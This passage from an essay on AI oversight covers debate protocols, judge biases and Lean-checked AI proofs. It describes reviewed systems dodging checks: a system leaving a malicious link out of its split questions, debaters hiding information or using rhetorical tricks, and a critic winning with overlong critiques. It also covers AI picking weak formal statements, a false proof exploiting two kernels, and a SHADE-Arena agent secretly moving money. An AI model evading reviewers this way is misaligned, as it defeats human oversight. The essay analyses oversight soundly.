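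If the system under review also does the splitting, it may leave the suspicious part out of the questions, as when GPT-5-mini divided a conversation containing a malicious link into questions about gardening. In prover-estimator debate, Alice chooses both how to split the claim and which part to examine next. Bob can protect himself by assigning low probabilities to the smaller claims, and training should teach Alice that unstable arguments lose. But debaters might still hide information in the smaller claims, which Brown-Cohen and colleagues list as an unsolved problem.

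Debate does not remove judges' biases either. In *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026) asked 369 people to judge debates about detective stories they had not read. In most debates, one side used a rhetorical trick, such as jargon, faulty logic or extra length. The tricks moved verdicts towards that side by 8.6 percentage points on average, whether or not that side was right, even though the other side could reply. Only 30% of the judges correctly identified the side using the trick, and those who did were less likely to choose that side.

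Liu and colleagues kept only tricks that worked on at least one of six AI judges, so the average trick would probably have less effect. But a model that trains against a judge also keeps the tricks that work on that judge. In early runs by Kenton and colleagues, the critic learned to win almost every debate by writing very long critiques, which the judge favoured. The team had to limit critiques to 150 words, which developers can do only if they know about the bias. The limit also made complicated mistakes harder to explain.

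Judges in the detective study did little better than chance overall. They were right 63% of the time when the side accusing the real culprit spoke first, and 41% when it spoke second. This looks like a large bias towards the first speaker, but some of the difference may come from how guilty the suspects seemed, because there were only four stories and the speaking order in each was fixed.

Adding judges helps if they make different mistakes, as the group votes in Carro's experiment suggest. But *SLMJury* (2026) found that the best AI judges made mostly the same mistakes, so the best panel of three was right 89.61% of the time, compared with 89.55% for the best single judge.

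The debate about primes shows why a judge's blind spot matters. Alice could have hidden her extra prime anywhere, but 91 is a good choice because many people think it looks prime. Even if Bob leads the judge straight to 91, a judge who trusts appearances will still side with Alice. In this case, the judge could check by dividing 91 by 7, but the last step in a debate about a diagnosis or a police file rarely has such a simple test.

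## Mathematical proofs checked by people and by computer

Someone who thinks 91 looks prime can find out that it isn't by dividing it by 7. Proof assistants are programs that make every step of a mathematical proof about as easy to check. In 2026, AI companies used a proof assistant called Lean to check AI-written proofs of some of the most famous open problems in mathematics. These proofs are the strongest evidence that better tools can repair human review, because the tools can catch a wrong step even if every reader overlooks it.

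### How Lean checks a proof

A Lean theorem has a statement and a proof. *Introduction to Lean* gives a very short one:

```
theorem four : 2 + 2 = 4 := by decide
```

The statement is "2 + 2 = 4", and "by decide" is the instruction to prove it by calculation. Lean turns this instruction into a complete formal proof and passes it to the kernel, a small program that accepts a proof only if every step follows fixed logical rules. Two rules define addition: n + 0 is n, and n plus the number after m is the number after n + m. Since 2 + 0 is 2, 2 + 1 is the number after 2, which is 3, and 2 + 2 is the number after 3, which is 4. No sequence of such steps leads to 2 + 2 = 5.

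The proof of a deep theorem needs many more steps, but the kernel checks them in the same way. The check doesn't depend on who wrote the proof or how persuasive the explanation is, and an author cannot skip a hard step by calling it obvious. Lean has a placeholder, "sorry", for a missing proof, as Overreacted's *The Math Is Haunted* explains, but anyone can use Lean to check whether a theorem depends on one. Lean's Comparator tool checks a finished proof against a separately written statement and a list of permitted assumptions.

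Anthropic's formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem is 13 million lines long, but nobody has to read the proof itself. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on the mathematician Kevin Buzzard's blog, reports that Buzzard's computer ran out of memory while processing it, so Anthropic provided access to a machine with 96 processor cores.

### A false proof that passed two checkers

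The kernel is a program too, so it can contain mistakes. Programmers have written several kernels independently, in different languages. According to slides from Lean (2026), disagreements between kernels expose bugs that neither would catch alone. This is another example of N-version programming, and it failed in July 2026.

On 25 July, Ramana Kumar published an AI-assisted "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture, a famous claim about whole numbers. The proof was wrong, but according to Machine Logic's *Why is it all in the kernel?*, both Lean's proof-checking kernel and an independent one called nanoda accepted it. It exploited a bug in Lean's kernel that nanoda did not have. Lean's release notes (2026) explain that Kumar had shown that a single proof could exploit both this bug and an unrelated one in nanoda.

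Knight and Leveson's programs often failed together because their programmers had misunderstood the same things. The two kernels had different bugs, and failed together because one proof exploited both. Independent checkers protect well against accidental errors, but less well against an author, human or AI, who searches for a proof that all of them will accept.

On 28 July, Kiran Gopinathan reduced the false proof to a small example and reported the bug. The developers say they released a fix just an hour later, in an account skybrian quotes in *Postmortem for Lean kernel soundness bug #14576*. The fix works for everyone who installs it, whereas teaching one radiologist to overcome a blind spot doesn't help other radiologists.

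### Whether the computer checked the right theorem

Buzzard's first question about any Lean proof is whether the formal statement means what it is supposed to mean. Fermat's Last Theorem concerns positive whole numbers and says that aⁿ + bⁿ never equals cⁿ when n is at least 3. The blog post gives this attempt at stating it:

```
∀ a b c n : ℕ, n ≥ 3 → a^n + b^n ≠ c^n
```

In words, for all natural numbers a, b, c and n, if n is at least 3, then aⁿ + bⁿ does not equal cⁿ. This looks right but is false, because Lean counts 0 as a natural number and 0³ + 0³ = 0³.

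That mistake would probably be noticed, because nobody could prove the statement. A statement that is too weak is more dangerous. If the statement had accidentally required n to be both at least 3 and less than 3, it would be trivially true because no such n exists, and the kernel would accept a proof of it. An AI system that tries several versions of a statement and keeps one it can prove will tend to keep a weak one. This would be selection against the reviewer, but in the statement instead of the proof.

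The reviewers of OpenAI's proof about quantum Yang–Mills theory found a statement that was too weak. The proof concerns whether this theory, which describes the carriers of the strong nuclear force, is mathematically well defined. The proof's validity did not depend on anyone reading the prose version, which runs to 1,147 pages according to Lausson's *Sous pression des mathématiciens, les physiciens chargés de vérifier la preuve secrète* (2026). Douglas, Gross and colleagues (2026) explained in *Proof by OpenAI of the existence of Quantum Yang-Mills Theory* that the five outside experts on the review committee could focus instead on whether the formal definitions and statements matched the standard ones.

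On 25 November, Douglas and colleagues reported that OpenAI's formal theorem had initially been "a bit too weak" to show that the theory it constructed was Yang–Mills theory. They wrote stronger tests, which the proof passed. They concluded that a computer can check whether a formal proof is valid, but that making sure it proves the announced theorem is harder. Five specialists found a weakness that the proof-checking kernel could not have detected, which counts against the claim that people cannot see the errors that matter.

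Checking the statement can still take a lot of work. In October 2026, the company Axiom released a formal proof of the classification of finite simple groups, which lists the basic building blocks of a kind of mathematical symmetry. The definitions needed to understand the theorem's statement take up about 5,600 lines in an AI-generated library. Buzzard had not met anyone who claimed to have carefully checked the most complicated of these definitions. He thought the best evidence that the statement was right was that Axiom's system had proved it.

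The Lean code released with a paper sometimes leaves out the paper's main theorem. Of the 290 mathematics papers with Lean code that OpenAI released in one batch, around 38 had code that did not state the main theorem. One paper claimed to prove a conjecture that had been open since 1960, but the main theorem in its Lean code was only a corollary from the paper. OpenAI never claimed otherwise, but a reader who hears that a paper was "checked in Lean" could easily assume that its main theorem was checked.

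### Credit, understanding and practical meaning

People had decided what would count as a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations that describe how fluids move, long before any AI system worked on it. The official Millennium Prize formulation lists four possible results, labelled A to D, and a proof of any one is enough. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) announced on 8 September that AI agents had proved C and D, showing that a fluid that starts at rest can reach unlimited speeds in a finite time, even if the outside force acting on it is smooth. The agents took about 88 hours to find the proof, and the model GPT-6 Astra took 17 more to write and check it in Lean. According to Quanta Magazine, the check gave mathematicians confidence that the result was correct.

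Checking a proof in Lean does not show who deserves credit for it. OpenAI began the project after hearing rumours that it later traced to work by Levent Alpöge of Anthropic and the mathematician Tristan Buckmaster. OpenAI denies that its researchers or agents saw that work before it was made public, but it cannot rule out that anonymised data from the pair's use of its products helped to improve its models. In the Yang–Mills case, Douglas and colleagues found that the proof did not properly credit the earlier work it relied on.

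A proof can also be correct without giving anyone much understanding. Henry Yuen proved a weaker version of one of OpenAI's theorems in 2016. In *On OpenAI and Quantum Parallel Repetition*, he presumes that the new proof is correct and mentions its Lean version. In November 2026, Alpöge announced a formally verified proof of the Riemann hypothesis. The Clay Mathematics Institute welcomed it in its *Millennium Prize Problems Update* (2026) but expected that reaching "rigorous human understanding" would be arduous. The institute's prize rules require both correctness and the broad acceptance that comes from understanding.

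For a final safeguard, correctness matters more than understanding, but people also have to work out what a correct theorem means in practice. Anthropic's results on lattice cryptography are an example. This encryption is meant to withstand quantum computers and relies on hard problems about regular grids of points in many dimensions. An unreleased Claude model found a quantum attack on some of these problems, and the proofs are machine-checked. Someone who read only that a fast attack had been proved might have concluded that the new encryption standards were broken.

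They are not, as Ryan (2026) explains in *Answering your questions about Anthropic's lattice cryptography results*. The theorem describes how the attack's cost grows as a quantity called n increases. An invented example shows how an attack can be faster in this sense but useless in practice. Suppose an old attack takes 2ⁿ steps and a new one takes n to the power of 20 × log₂ n:

| n | Old attack | New attack |
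|---|---|---|
| 256 | 2^256 steps | 2^1,280 steps |
| 1,024 | 2^1,024 steps | 2^2,000 steps |
| 4,096 | 2^4,096 steps | 2^2,880 steps |
| 16,384 | 2^16,384 steps | 2^3,920 steps |

The new attack is far better for large n but far worse at 256, the value that the current standards use.

CIRG's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026), by a group of cryptographers, found that even 2^1,000 quantum operations would be far too few to break the smallest versions of the standards. The group expects the attack to improve, and recommends combining encryption schemes with different mathematical foundations. They used AI models to help optimise the attack and estimate how many operations it needs. If they and the models share a wrong assumption about how much the attack can improve, the check of Anthropic's theorem will not reveal it.

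### Errors in ordinary prose

Without a proof assistant, readers must find the mistakes in an AI-written proof themselves. In February 2026, a group of mathematicians published First Proof, a set of ten research problems whose solutions they had kept private. OpenAI posted its attempts on 14 February. According to The Sociable, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, wrote that expert feedback suggested six of them, including the solution to problem 2, had "a high chance of being correct". By 20 February, after the organisers' commentary and further analysis by mathematicians, OpenAI's *Our First Proof submissions* (2026) conceded that its solution to problem 2 was probably wrong.

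The mistaken judgement therefore lasted at most six days in public, and Scientific American reported early that mathematicians had found possible holes in at least one of the six proofs. The correction was quick, but conditions were unusually good because the organisers already had solutions and many specialists were looking for mistakes. The experts' first approval was also informal, so the episode does not show how often proper refereeing fails.

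The next round used proper refereeing. *First Proof Second Batch* (Abouzaid, Srivastava and colleagues, 2026) describes how about 30 experts graded 39 solutions by four AI systems, with at least two referees for each solution. Seven of the ten new problems received at least one solution that was essentially flawless or needed only minor revisions. A recurring fault was that solutions covered routine steps in meticulous detail but glossed over the hardest ones. Some justified a key claim by "standard arguments" or cited papers that did not contain the result. A hurried reader could mistake the detail for rigour, but the referees noticed the gaps, and Lean would not have accepted a proof with steps missing.

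Experts can also confirm that a prose proof is correct. In May 2026, prominent mathematicians verified an OpenAI model's disproof of a central conjecture in geometry, according to MIRI's *The Erdős Proof and AI Capabilities* (2026).

Some errors escape even expert readers. The original proof of the classification of finite simple groups fills roughly 15,000 pages by about 100 mathematicians (Axiom, *Formalizing the Enormous Theorem*, 2026). While formalising it, Cureton, Ilin and colleagues found an issue in a published argument supporting a key result, the Unbalanced Group Theorem (*The Classification of Finite Simple Groups, formalized in Lean*). According to Cook's *The Unbalanced Group Theorem* (2026), the theorem is true but its proof was wrong. Axiom's team proved it another way.

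### Is checking easier than producing?

Paul Christiano, one of the researchers behind the diamond-in-the-vault problem, argued in 2022 that evaluating work is generally much easier than producing it, including in AI safety research. If he is right, people could supervise AI systems whose research they could not do themselves. Mathematics provides plenty of evidence that checking is easier. A proof can take years to find but days to referee, and the First Proof referees graded most of those 39 solutions at a two-day meeting.

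John Wentworth, another alignment researcher, disputed the general claim later that year. He argued that people get this intuition from problems such as solving equations, where checking a proposed solution is easy. Computer scientists group such problems together because their solutions are easy to check, which makes the group a poor guide to other problems. His counterexample is writing a program that eventually stops. Such a program is easy to write, but no method can determine for every program whether it will stop.

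Wentworth's example shows that checking is not always easier, but it doesn't show how often checking is easier in practice. If the programmer also has to supply a proof that the program stops, checking becomes mechanical because the programmer has done the difficult part. Similarly, GPT-6 Astra spent 17 hours turning the Navier–Stokes proof into Lean, which made checking it mechanical. How hard an answer is to check therefore depends partly on what evidence its producer has to supply, and a reviewer can refuse an answer that comes without that evidence.

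Christiano's argument is strongest when people have to choose the best of several ideas, because they can recognise a valuable idea without finding every flaw in it. Reviewers acting as a final safeguard have a harder task, since one missed flaw may be enough to cause harm. Debate's theoretical guarantees also depend on steps that are easy to check, and for many questions no producer, however capable, can supply them. For example, an adviser who recommends a change to pension policy cannot prove that it will turn out well in 30 years.

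### When there is no formal specification

Programmers can use Lean to check software as well as mathematics, as long as somebody writes a specification, a formal statement of what the program should do. In an example from Lean's slides, the specification for a file compression program is that compressing any data up to a certain size and then decompressing it returns exactly the original data. A proof of this covers every input within the limit, which no set of tests could do.

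Even this specification is incomplete. It requires only that the data come back intact, so a program that made files no smaller would also satisfy it.

Other errors can lie outside the part of a program that the proof covers. Symbolic Software (2026) published five vulnerabilities in cryptographic libraries made by Cryspen, a company that uses formal verification. Cryspen replied that nobody had found a bug in the verified code. Both can be right, because attackers can also exploit weaknesses in the unverified code.

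Moving human review from the output to the specification has advantages. People can write a specification before the AI system starts work, which prevents the system from choosing one that is easy to satisfy. They can test it on cases where they know the right answer, and many people can examine it over the years. But a blind spot in the specification affects every output that relies on it, and the computer will accept all of them. If an AI system writes the specification as well as the program, the reviewer has to notice what the specification leaves out, the same kind of task that reviewers of AI summaries find difficult.

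Most of what people ask advanced AI to do has no complete specification. Software could prove that a benefits system applies an income limit correctly, but not that the limit is fair to a family in unusual circumstances. It could check the calculations in a research proposal, but not whether the question is worth five years of a laboratory's work. Good medical advice has no formal definition either, because a doctor may have to weigh a longer life against what the patient most wants to do with it.

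An agent's conduct is partly an exception, because some rules for it are precise enough to enforce. A company can prevent an agent from writing outside a particular folder or paying an account that is not on an approved list. The payment rule would have stopped the agent in SHADE-Arena that secretly moved money to an unauthorised account. It would not stop 200 small payments to approved companies that turn out to have the same owner, unless someone had anticipated this and added a rule against it.
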